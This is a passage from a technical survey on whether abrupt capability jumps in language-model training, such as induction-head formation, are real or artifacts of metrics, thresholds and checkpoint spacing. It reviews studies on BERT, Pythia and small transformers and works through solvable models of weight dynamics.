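Models whose curves coincide when plotted against *L* can still look very different when plotted over time, because their losses fall at different speeds. But plotting against *L* also has problems. An ability that improves while the overall loss stays constant would look like a vertical jump. The loss in this task also includes the errors on the vectors that test recall, so the two axes are not independent. And in the larger models, the held-out loss rose again late in training as they overfitted, so two checkpoints can have the same *L*.

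Daniels and colleagues found a similar split in OLMo-2 7B. They gave it two worked examples of translation from English to Spanish, labeled only "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the translation rose sharply around step 50,000, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When they changed the labels to "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap disappeared. The model could already start a translation, but it couldn't yet infer from two examples that the task was to translate. A score that requires the whole answer to be right can't exceed the accuracy on the first token, so it would not have shown the earlier progress on the second.

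### Three rules for dating a jump

Once the axis is fixed, a researcher still needs a rule for saying when the metric *f* starts to rise. One rule picks the largest change of slope over an interval Δ:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \big\{[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\big\}$$

The formula comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), a study of the language model BERT. It finds the point where a curve bends most sharply, although Aoyama and colleagues describe it as the point of "sharpest slope". On an S-shaped curve, that bend comes before the steepest point. For a measure that falls, such as loss, the formula as written finds the end of the drop instead of its start.

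A simpler rule takes the first time the metric reaches a threshold *c*:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : f(t) \ge c\,\}$$

Aoyama and colleagues instead fit three connected straight lines, with slopes $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ and bends (knots) at $k_1$ and $k_2$:

$$g(t) = a + b_1 t + (b_2-b_1)\max(0,\,t-k_1) + (b_3-b_2)\max(0,\,t-k_2)$$

A least-squares fit to the measured curve determines the six numbers in *g*. The onset is the first knot, $k_1$.

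The rules disagree even on a curve without noise. Take a score that follows

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-5)/0.5}}$$

over a run of 10 billion tokens, with *t* in billions. It passes 10% at 3.90 and 90% at 6.10, so its transition width is 2.2 billion tokens. The dates below assume closely spaced checkpoints.

| Rule | Setting | Date, in billions of tokens | Score at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change of slope | Δ = 0.1 billion | 4.34 | 0.21 |
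| Largest change of slope | Δ = 2 billion | 3.77 | 0.08 |
| First crossing | *c* = 0.05 | 3.53 | 0.05 |
| First crossing | *c* = 0.5 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| First knot of three lines | Whole run | 3.87 | 0.09 |

The dates span almost 1.5 billion tokens, two-thirds of the transition width. Two studies could therefore date the emergence of an ability a billion tokens apart even if their curves were identical. Two metrics on the same run could also appear to start at different times if each has its own threshold.

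Sparse checkpoints make this worse. With a checkpoint every 2.1 billion tokens, as in Pythia, the score is 0.17 at 4.2 billion and 0.93 at 6.3 billion, so the threshold rule with *c* = 0.5 gives 6.3 billion instead of 5.0 billion. A threshold date can be late by up to the full gap between checkpoints unless the researcher interpolates. The three lines pass exactly through all six points from step 0 to step 5,000, with the first knot at 3.75 billion. This fit is not evidence about the curve's shape, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and only six points to match.

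The threshold rule gives the same checkpoint whether the axis shows steps, tokens or their logarithm. The other two rules depend on slopes, so a logarithmic axis changes the dates they give. With a very short interval, the slope rule dates the jump to about 4.5 billion tokens on a logarithmic axis instead of 4.34 billion.

Aoyama and colleagues chose three segments because their curves showed a flat start, an abrupt improvement and a plateau. A three-segment fit is reasonable for dating a jump that is plainly there, but it can't be evidence for that shape because it assumes it. Suppose a score grows with the square of the number of tokens, with no plateau or corner. The best three-segment fit to a 10-billion-token run puts the first knot, which would be read as the onset, at 3.33 billion tokens, a third of the way through. If training continues to 20 billion tokens, the onset moves to 6.67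 billion.

The slope rule has a similar weakness. The slope of that curve changes by an equal amount everywhere, so noise alone would determine the date. Only the threshold rule, of the three, can return no date, which happens when the metric never reaches the threshold.

### Dates that depend on the last layer

A date read from a model's output can also depend on how developed the readout is. The readout is the matrix that converts the model's final internal state into a score for every token. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 scores "is" higher than "are". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same internal state, "are" scored higher. The internal state already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the early readout didn't yet convert it into a higher score for "are".

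He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganizes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads form in Pythia during the same stretch. In small models trained from scratch, raising only the readout's learning rate closed the gap between internal information and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They didn't test induction heads, but recall accuracy, mean rank and logit attribution all pass through the readout, so the timing of their onsets could partly reflect when the readout develops. The prefix-matching score doesn't have this problem, because it uses only attention weights.

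## Jumps that remain when accuracy is replaced by a continuous measure

If a scoring threshold creates a jump, rescoring the same checkpoints with a continuous measure should flatten it. Three groups have tried this on training runs, using grammar tests, exam questions and short copying prompts. In all three cases, a jump or at least a clear bend remained. Barez and colleagues cite results like these to argue that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

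If a jump remains under a continuous measure, we can conclude only that a threshold didn't create it. Any further conclusion depends on where the measure starts. Next-token probability starts near zero, where early gains are hard to see. When a model chooses between two or four given answers, the probability of the right one starts at 50% or 25%, where even small gains are visible.

### Grammar in BERT

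Chen and colleagues, whose 2023 paper introduced the slope rule for dating jumps, trained BERT from three random seeds. BERT is a masked language model, which means it is trained to predict the 15% of tokens hidden in a passage from the text on both sides. The study is about grammar, not in-context learning, but it has the best loss curve of the three studies.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. That stretch covers about 1.3 billion tokens and 3% of the 300,000 steps the researchers analysed. The loss is an average of log-probabilities, so neither a threshold nor the flat bottom end of the probability scale can have produced this drop.

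Two measures of grammar changed during the same stretch of training. One tests whether attention heads have specialized in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. For each word, it checks whether the word a head connects to it most strongly is its correct grammatical partner. This score spiked as the loss began to drop, then levelled off. The other measure is accuracy on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct on a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. BLiMP accuracy began to rise after the attention score did, while the loss was still falling.

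Both scores have thresholds, so Chen and colleagues replaced them. For attention, they plotted the weight on the right partner. For BLiMP, they plotted the relative probability

$$\frac{p}{p+\bar p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \ln p - \ln \bar p$$

where $p$ belongs to the grammatical sentence and $\bar p$ to the other. The breaks remained clear in both.

The BLiMP result is stronger evidence of an abrupt change than the attention result, because attention weights come out of a softmax, which delays and steepens their rise. The relative probability rises most steeply with $d$ at $d = 0$, where the model has no preference. If every pair started there and $d$ grew steadily, the curve would rise fastest at the beginning and then flatten. The formula therefore doesn't explain a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, unless the model starts with strong preferences for the wrong sentence in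 many pairs. Chen and colleagues judge the breaks from the plots and give no transition widths.

The breaks also remained when steps on the horizontal axis were replaced with three measures of how far the weights had moved, so unusually large updates during those steps can't explain them.

Chen and colleagues' most informative experiment kept the same metrics but changed the training by adding a penalty for attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the penalized model scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for the ordinary model, and its loss was 2.02 instead of 1.77. It showed no clear break in either grammar measure. Its loss began to drop earlier, around step 6,000, and then fell much more gradually. Since the loss is the same metric for both models, the difference in shape must come from the training or from the checkpoints. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints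 less often later in training, which could make the ordinary model's later drop look more sudden than it was.

The penalty may also have suppressed something other than syntactic attention. Across 25 fully trained BERT models, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues add that the breaks might disappear with better optimizer settings. If so, the jump depends on how they trained the model, but it still happened in these runs.

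### Exam questions and a threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained much larger models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted each checkpoint's test scores against its pretraining loss.

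On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems), all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The MMLU and C-Eval prompts contain worked examples, so these two are few-shot tests, although the answers depend mostly on knowledge from training.

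One of the eight smoother tests is a reading test called RACE. Like MMLU, it consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt and is scored by accuracy, but RACE scores improved from the start. The accuracy metric alone therefore can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that the scores differ because RACE is easier, since it supplies the text that contains the answer.

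They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. For four options, they define the Brier score of one question as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} (y_j - \hat y_j)^2$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Accuracy and correct-option probability both turned upward at the same loss threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, had already been falling before it, which looks like the steady progress that the artifact explanation predicts.

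Du and colleagues reply that this early fall isn't progress on the task. A model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% scores

$$0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5 if the right answers are spread evenly across the four options. A model that puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. That is half the score, but neither model uses the question, and the second has only learned not to favour a letter. On this view, a Brier score is evidence of ability only once it drops below 0.75, which happened at the threshold.

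The argument works here because accuracy was also at chance. It doesn't work in general, since an overconfident model can score above 0.75 even when its accuracy is well above chance. A model that always puts 100% on one option and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.80.

Du and colleagues make the same argument against Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA results, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that those scores were divided by the number of options, because otherwise the smallest model would have one implausibly good score. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest model did better than that. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly while still performing worse than guessing.

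A jump in the correct-option probability is harder to dismiss as an artifact, because that probability is almost linear in the correct option's logit over the relevant range. Suppose the model raises this logit by *m* above what it would be if the model ignored the question. The table gives the average probability of the correct option for a model with no preference among the letters and for one that favours a single letter by 4 nats.

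| Logit advantage *m* of the right option | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for a letter | 25% | 35% | 48% | 60% |
| Strong preference for one letter | 25% | 26% | 28% | 30% |

In the first row, each half-unit of *m* adds 10 to 12 percentage points, so a flat curve would mean that *m* was flat, and a bend would mean that *m* had started to grow. The second row shows that this inference could fail if a model strongly favours one letter, because the model could be using the question more and more while its average probability hardly moved. The early Brier scores above 0.75 show that the models did have uneven preferences then.

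Du and colleagues don't plot the average log-odds of the right option against the wrong ones, which would settle this because a preference for one letter cancels out when the right answers are spread evenly across the letters.

Their result also mainly shows that improvement starts late. They write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below the threshold. Because the loss falls slowly late in training, a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss can be slow when plotted against tokens. The checkpoints were also 43 billion tokens apart, too far to detect a rise as narrow as the phase change. The study supports the claim that an ability can stay at chance for a long time under continuous measures, but not the claim that it then appears suddenly.

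### Next-token probability in 50 Pythia runs

The study closest to in-context learning is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani and colleagues. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size.

The researchers tested four abilities, each with a single prompt:

- copying the last token of a string that appears twice
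- completing a word whose first part has come up before, where an induction head is enough
- continuing a numbered list
- identifying an indirect object, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary"

They counted an ability as present if the right token was the model's top choice at the final checkpoint. To find when it appeared, they used a binary search, which needs only about eight of the 154 checkpoints. This works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which they confirmed for these prompts. The search would fail on the arithmetic test of Wen and colleagues, where accuracy fell to zero and then recovered.

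On the string-copying prompt, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The timing varied widely between seeds, though larger models succeeded earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stays very small and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Baherwani and colleagues chose single prompts because performance on different prompts for the same task jumps at different times, even within one run. This choice is also a weakness of the design, because the timing of the jump on one prompt doesn't establish when performance on the task as a whole improves.

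The other problem is that Pythia's later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so the plotted jump could have taken almost that long. The same group also trained its own 160-million-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, or about every 21 million tokens. That would be often enough to measure how long a jump takes, but the group used those runs to compare when abilities appear after different kinds of preliminary training.

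### What log-probability adds

Baherwani and colleagues argue that a jump in the probability of the correct token is not an artifact of the metric, because probability is continuous. But a steady rise in log-odds can look like a jump in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

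A steady rise in log-odds could explain the Pythia jumps only if they come early in training. Suppose the probability goes from 5% at one checkpoint to 50% at the next, 1,000 steps later, so that its log-odds rise by 2.9. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts at log-odds of about −10.8. To reach 50% at step 3,000 at a steady rate, the log-odds would have to rise by 3.6 every 1,000 steps, which is enough to produce the jump without any change in the rate of learning. To reach 50% at step 20,000, they would have to rise by only 0.54 every 1,000 steps, and going from 5% to 50% would take more than five checkpoints. A late jump between two neighbouring checkpoints therefore means that the rise in log-odds sped up.

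The variation between seeds is therefore useful, because runs that acquire an ability late are better evidence against the artifact explanation than runs that acquire it early, even if their probability curves look identical. Plotting log-odds for the same checkpoints would test that explanation directly, but Baherwani and colleagues show only probabilities for Pythia.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses a continuous measure on Pythia models. For the indirect-object task, it plots the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the difference between their log-probabilities. It reports that abilities tend to develop after about the same number of tokens in models of different sizes. This contrasts with the finding that larger models are earlier, but the two studies date different events. The logit difference can start to grow long before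 "Mary" becomes the top choice among all tokens, and a small model might take longer to get from the first point to the second.

A weakness of log-probability is that it also improves for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Du and colleagues raise this objection to a 2022 study of training trajectories, which found that the log-probability of correct options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The wrong options also became more probable, and their log-probabilities diverged from those of the correct options only at the end of training. For most of the run, the smooth curve showed that the models were getting better at predicting text that looks like an answer, not that they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

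The same problem complicates the best evidence that accuracy makes abilities seem to appear later than they do. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers of six sizes on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, with about 200 checkpoints in most runs. On every task, accuracy took 3 to 15 times as many training steps to pass 50% as log-probability took to pass its midpoint. When the smallest model was trained to add two-digit numbers, accuracy passed 50% at step 5,700, so log-probability would have passed its midpoint between steps 380 and 1,900.

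Accuracy was typically still between 0% and 15% when log-probability passed its midpoint, so Billa argues that the midpoint doesn't mark when models acquire the ability. The arithmetic supports this. The models choose among 41 characters, so an even guess has a loss of 3.71 nats per character. Halfway from there to zero is 1.86 nats, which corresponds to a 16% probability of the correct character. A model that gets each character right with that probability gets a three-character answer right 0.4% of the time. Learning just that the answer consists of digits takes a model 38% of the way from an even guess to a perfect score.

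Billa's results therefore show that log-probability begins to improve long before accuracy does, as expected under the artifact explanation. But two dates aren't enough to establish whether the improvement was gradual.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Rescoring can only give a new reading of what a checkpoint already does. Baherwani and colleagues also changed what the checkpoint does, with a technique called patching, which replaces part of a model's computation with the corresponding part from another run. Their procedure has four steps:

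1. They take the first checkpoint that has the ability and the one just before it.
2. They run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record where each head attends.
3. They run the prompt through the earlier checkpoint but force one head to use its later attention pattern, leaving everything else as it was, and note how much the probability of the right token rises. They repeat this for every head.
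4. They pick the 16 heads with the largest effect and patch them all at once.

The earlier model then recovers most of the later model's performance. Patching fewer heads recovers less of it, so the ability depends on several heads together. On the string-copying prompt, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another had learned to attend to the token to copy, the same division of labour as in an induction head.

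The metric is the same before and after patching, so the rise must come from the attention patterns, not from the choice of metric. The earlier model therefore already had most of the other parts it needed, including the ability to pass on the information it attended to, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

Copying, however, consists mostly of attending to the right token. In the indirect-object example, one head attends mainly to "John" at the earlier checkpoint and to "Mary" at the later one, so forcing the earlier model to attend to "Mary" comes close to giving it the answer. The patched pattern also depends on the later model's lower-layer computations, not just on that head's own weights. The experiment therefore identifies the step the earlier model is missing but doesn't show how the model learned it.

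Baherwani and colleagues pick the 16 heads by their effect on a prompt and then measure the combined effect on that same prompt, which makes a large result more likely. On different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the selected sets shared on average 23% of their combined members, compared with about 5% for random sets. This is clear evidence that the models use some of the same heads across prompts, but most of the selected heads still differ from prompt to prompt.

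The measured effect of patching also depends on the metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In one comparison, the last token of the subject's name stood out by a ratio of 4.33 with probability as the metric, but only 1.22 with logit difference. Baherwani and colleagues rank heads by the change in probability, and ranking them by logits might pick different ones.

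Patching also doesn't measure how quickly the attention patterns changed between the two checkpoints. It would give the same result whether they switched within a few steps or shifted steadily.

### A loss that falls one row at a time

To study the speed directly, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task and measured the loss throughout. Each example starts with 16 random bits, followed by 16 output bits. Every output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. A fixed table *A* with 16 rows lists which three inputs each output depends on:

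$$f(x) = Ax \bmod 2$$

The model has one layer and eight attention heads. To predict an output bit, it has to attend to the right three inputs, so learning the task amounts to learning the rows of *A*.

The total loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped sharply between them. When the researchers plotted the loss on each output bit separately, they found that each drop occurred when the model learned one row. The loss on that bit fell from about 0.69 nats, which is chance level, to zero, while the losses on bits in other rows did not change. Learning one row lowers the average loss over the 16 output bits by 0.043 nats. The order and timing in which the model learned the rows varied with the seed.

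These are jumps in log-probability for a single kind of token, so neither a threshold nor the flat end of the probability scale can explain them. But the loss on this task doesn't reflect partial progress. A model that attends to only two of the three relevant inputs still has a 50% chance of being correct, because the third can reverse the answer, so the loss stays at 0.69 nats until the model uses all three.

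Attention could therefore have been improving gradually during the plateau. To check, the researchers tracked the entropy of each head's attention, which measures how evenly it is spread. During one drop in the loss, between about steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads also fell sharply. This makes a long, gradual improvement beforehand less likely but doesn't rule it out, because entropy changes little while attention is nearly even. A head that gave each of the three right inputs twice the weight of each of the other 13 would have an entropy of 2.73 nats, compared with 2.77 for perfectly even attention.

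Better evidence about the cause of the plateaus comes from an experiment that added a bonus to the raw attention scores at the positions listed in *A*, so the model no longer had to find them. The model then learned the task almost immediately, without the long plateaus. In a harder version, where each output depends on eight inputs, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bonus finished in under 1,000. Loss was the metric in both cases, so the plateaus came from the difficulty of finding the right attention pattern, not from the metric.

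Another version of the experiment requires in-context learning. Each sequence shows a row of coloured cells changing over 16 time steps. One of 256 possible rules determines each new cell from three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the model has to work out which rule applies from the earlier rows. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows got longer, the loss stayed flat for longer and then fell more abruptly, and with 512 cells it didn't fall at all in 10,000 training steps. When training included a bonus for attending to the right cells, the loss stayed flat for only about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

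In this experiment, the same metric gives a gradual curve or an abrupt one depending on how hard it is to find the relevant tokens. Runs with longer rows also differed in having fewer sequences in each update, because the researchers kept the number of tokens per update fixed. In both artificial tasks, the right positions are the same in every example. But an induction head has to find its target by content, at a different position each time, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that such patterns may develop differently.

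## What a solvable model of training predicts for each metric

In a real training run, researchers measure a metric only at saved checkpoints and have to infer what happened in the weights. For a few very small models, they can write a formula for the weights throughout training, then calculate every metric at every moment and see which ones change abruptly.

### Two weights and one product

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output depends only on their product, $w = ab$. The correct value of *w* is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

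$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w)^2$$

Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, each weight moves downhill on the loss:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-w), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-w)$$

The product rule then gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\frac{db}{dt} + b\frac{da}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-w)$$

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so $a^2+b^2 = 2w$ and

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(1-w), \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{w_0}-1\right)e^{-2t}}$$

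where $w_0$ is the starting value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this S-shaped curve for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The log-odds of *w* rise by exactly 2 per unit of time. This is the steady path that the earlier comparison of scoring rules simply assumed, with τ equal to one half, but here it follows from the training itself.

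The curve reaches its midpoint at $t = \frac{1}{2}\ln(1/w_0 - 1)$, which is 4.6 if *w* starts at $10^{-4}$ and 9.2 if it starts at $10^{-8}$. The transition width is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in both cases. A smaller starting value therefore delays the rise without making it faster. But on a plot scaled to fit the whole run, the rise looks about twice as steep in the second case because the plateau before it is twice as long.

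The table follows one run that starts at *w* = 0.0001. The last column is a thresholded score: 1 if *w* is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Time | *w* | Loss | ln *w* | Thresholded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | −9.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.499 | −7.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 | −5.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 | −0.4 | 1 |
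| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 | −0.1 | 1 |

The loss falls by only 1% in the first two units of time, then by more than 80% of its starting value between times 3 and 5. ln *w* rises at a steady rate through the loss plateau and levels off as the loss drops. The thresholded score stays flat until time 4.6, when it steps up.

The plateau in the loss is real, because the model's error hardly changes while *w* is tiny compared with 1. But the model is still learning during that time, and *w* is 54 times larger at time 2 than at the start.

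The plateau occurs because the two weights are multiplied. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so when both are small, both change slowly. With a single weight and the same loss function, $dw/dt = 1-w$, so *w* rises fastest at the start. Its transition width is also exactly $\ln 9$. The second weight therefore delays the rise but doesn't make it narrower.

Both weights have to start small for this to happen. Saxe and colleagues point out that $a^2-b^2$ stays constant during training. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0, then $a^2+b^2$ is 1 at the start, and *w* rises immediately even though it starts at zero.

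In principle, the loss contains the same early signal as ln *w*, since $0.5 - \mathcal{L}$ is almost equal to *w* while *w* is small, but measured losses are noisy. If the noise hides any change smaller than 0.01, the fall in loss becomes visible at time 2.3, halfway to the midpoint. Someone who could measure *w* directly could predict the midpoint correctly by extrapolating ln *w* from times 0 and 1. But they would have to know which product of weights to track and at what value it would stop growing, and in a language model, researchers usually learn this only after the ability has appeared.

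### One drop or several in linear attention

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found the same mathematics in a model that has to learn from its context. Each prompt contains *N* pairs of an input vector *x* and a number *y*, followed by a query input whose *y* the model must predict. Within a prompt, every *y* is the same linear function of its *x*. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

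Their model has one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each head has a value weight that scales its output, and key and query weights that determine how strongly it attends to each position. Theorists often merge the key and query weights into a single matrix. The prediction then depends on the product of the value weight and this matrix, both of which are trained, as in the two-weight model.

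If the inputs vary equally in all *D* directions and the prompts are long, the model's prediction is the correct one multiplied by

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\sqrt{D}}{w_{\text{init}}^2}-1\right)e^{-2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}$$

where $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial size of the weights in each layer and τ sets the speed of training. This is the two-weight curve with different constants. The loss stays on a plateau and then drops once. The length of the plateau grows with $\ln(1/w_{\text{init}})$, so reducing the initial weights from 0.1 to 0.000001 makes it about six times as long.

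Real transformers keep the key and query weights separate, so the prediction depends on a product of three trained quantities. In the simplest version, where each head can respond to only one direction in the input, the loss drops *D* times, with a plateau before each drop. At each drop, one head learns one more direction, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most. In one experiment, the inputs had four directions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt had 31 pairs. The theory predicts a starting loss of 1.00, plateaus at 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. The simulations matched these levels well.

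A threshold could hide this staircase. If a researcher counted the task as learned once the loss fell below 0.3, the plot would show one jump, at the third drop.

The third factor also changes which measure rises steadily. When the variance in a direction is 1 and the prompts are long, the equation that Zhang and colleagues derive for a head during a drop is

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2 - a^5$$

which is also what three equal weights follow if their product is $w = a^3$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-w)^2$. The table compares products of one, two and three equal weights.

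| | One weight | Two weights | Three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, starting from *w* = 0.0001 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 20.7 |
| Midpoint, starting from *w* = 0.00000001 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 463 |
| Transition width of *w* | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

With three weights, the plateau can be hundreds of times longer than the transition, although the transition is hardly any narrower than with one weight. During the plateau, ln *w* still rises, but it speeds up and no longer follows a straight line. Raising *w* from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes 11.5 units of time, the next tenfold increase takes 5.4, and the one after that takes 2.6. Here, it is $1/a$ that changes at a constant rate early on, so no single rescaling makes progress during the plateau look steady in every model.

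Zhang and colleagues also varied how many pairs of key and query weights share one value weight. With eight input directions, the loss had eight plateaus when each head had one pair, but only two conspicuous ones when each head had four. Once a head's value weight has grown, it speeds up the growth of the other key and query weights in that head, just as a large *a* removes the delay in the two-weight model.

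Increasing the initial weights shortened the plateaus. At the largest setting, the loss fell smoothly and exponentially from the start. With the same task and metric, the loss can therefore drop once, drop several times or decline smoothly, depending on the model's structure and initial weights.

The formulas don't cover softmax attention, but in simulations it behaved similarly, with one drop in loss for merged weights and several for separate ones. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024), which includes the symbol-prediction experiment, also reports learning in steps with softmax attention in another experiment. Small transformers learned to use symbol frequencies, then the previous symbol, and then the previous two symbols, with long plateaus between the stages.

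### How the parts of an induction head depend on one another

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studies a task that an induction head can solve. A prompt has eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item from the same class as one of the eight. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that chooses one of 32 labels. To test in-context learning, Reddy used new classes with randomly assigned labels, so the network couldn't rely on memorized answers.

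Accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose at random among the labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The probability that it answered with some label from the prompt, right or wrong, therefore rose well before the jump. First-layer attention from each label to the item before it rose only at the jump, as did second-layer attention from the target to the correct label.

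To explain the jump, Reddy reduced the network to three numbers: β for the first layer, α for the second and ξ for the classifier. With *N* pairs in the prompt, the first layer puts a weight of *q* on the preceding item, and the second layer gives the correct label a raw score advantage of *y*:

$$q = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}, \qquad y = \alpha q$$

The classifier then gives the correct label an advantage of *z* logits over the other labels in the prompt, and of *z′* over the labels that aren't in it:

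$$z = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}$$

With *K* possible labels, the loss in nats is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left[1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(K-N)e^{-z'}\right]$$

The three functions are nested, so each part affects the loss only through the next one. Changing α or β has no effect on the loss while ξ is 0, and changing β has no effect while α is 0. All three start at zero, where only ξ has a gradient. It has one because a larger ξ helps the network rule out labels that aren't in the prompt, which lowers the loss from ln 32 (3.47 nats) towards ln 8 (2.08 nats). As ξ grows, α gets a gradient, and as α grows, β gets one too.

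The last step can have a large effect. With ξ = 10, α = 5 and an untrained first layer, *q* is 1/9, the second layer puts 10% of its attention on the correct label, and the loss is 2.68 nats. Raising *q* to 0.5 increases that attention to 43% and lowers the loss to 0.37. When *q* is 0.9, the attention is 85% and the loss is 0.01. Reddy describes this part of the loss surface as a cliff. It resembles the effect of multiplication in the two-weight model, but the exponentials in the softmax make it steeper.

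Reddy tested this explanation by removing the slow phase. If there are only eight possible labels and every prompt contains all of them, the network gains nothing by learning to choose among the labels in the prompt. In the formula, $K-N$ is then zero, so ξ has no gradient at the start either. Only two of six networks trained this way learned the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. Early progress on this cruder skill therefore made the later jump more reliable, even though accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

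*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves a similar order directly from gradient descent. Of the 19 numbers that describe its minimal transformer, the three that form the induction head correspond to Reddy's three. The number in the output layer grows first, then the one in the second attention layer, then the one in the first attention layer.

Untrained softmax attention returns an average of everything in the prompt, including the correct label. The output layer can use this average immediately, although the signal weakens as the number of pairs *N* grows. The second layer then gets a much weaker gradient, because that gradient depends on a faint signal from the untrained first layer. Once the output and second layers are in place, the first layer gets a strong gradient and develops quickly.

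The proof shows that the output number emerges after a time proportional to *N* and the two attention numbers after times proportional to *N*². With four times as many pairs, the induction head should therefore take about sixteen times as long to emerge. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the target always matches the last pair, and that only the three numbers can change.

These dates also depend on a threshold, since in the proof a number counts as having emerged when it passes 0.5. In an attention layer, a value of 0.5 is still a weak preference, because it multiplies a position's attention relative to the others by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A part could therefore emerge by this rule before its attention pattern looked any different on a plot.

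*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2024) proves that training can also make hidden progress when several softmax attention heads divide the work. The model in the paper learns several regression tasks at once. During a warm-up phase, the loss falls slowly while each head gradually begins to specialize in one task. The loss then falls rapidly as the heads finish specializing.

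### A discontinuity in the amount of data

The two-weight curve is steep but continuous. *Phase Transitions in Attention* derives a true discontinuity for softmax attention, but it occurs as the size of the training set changes. The theory covers the first half of an induction head, a single layer that has to attend to the previous token and copy it. For each number of training examples, the theory gives the most probable attention pattern, given those examples and a preference for small weights.

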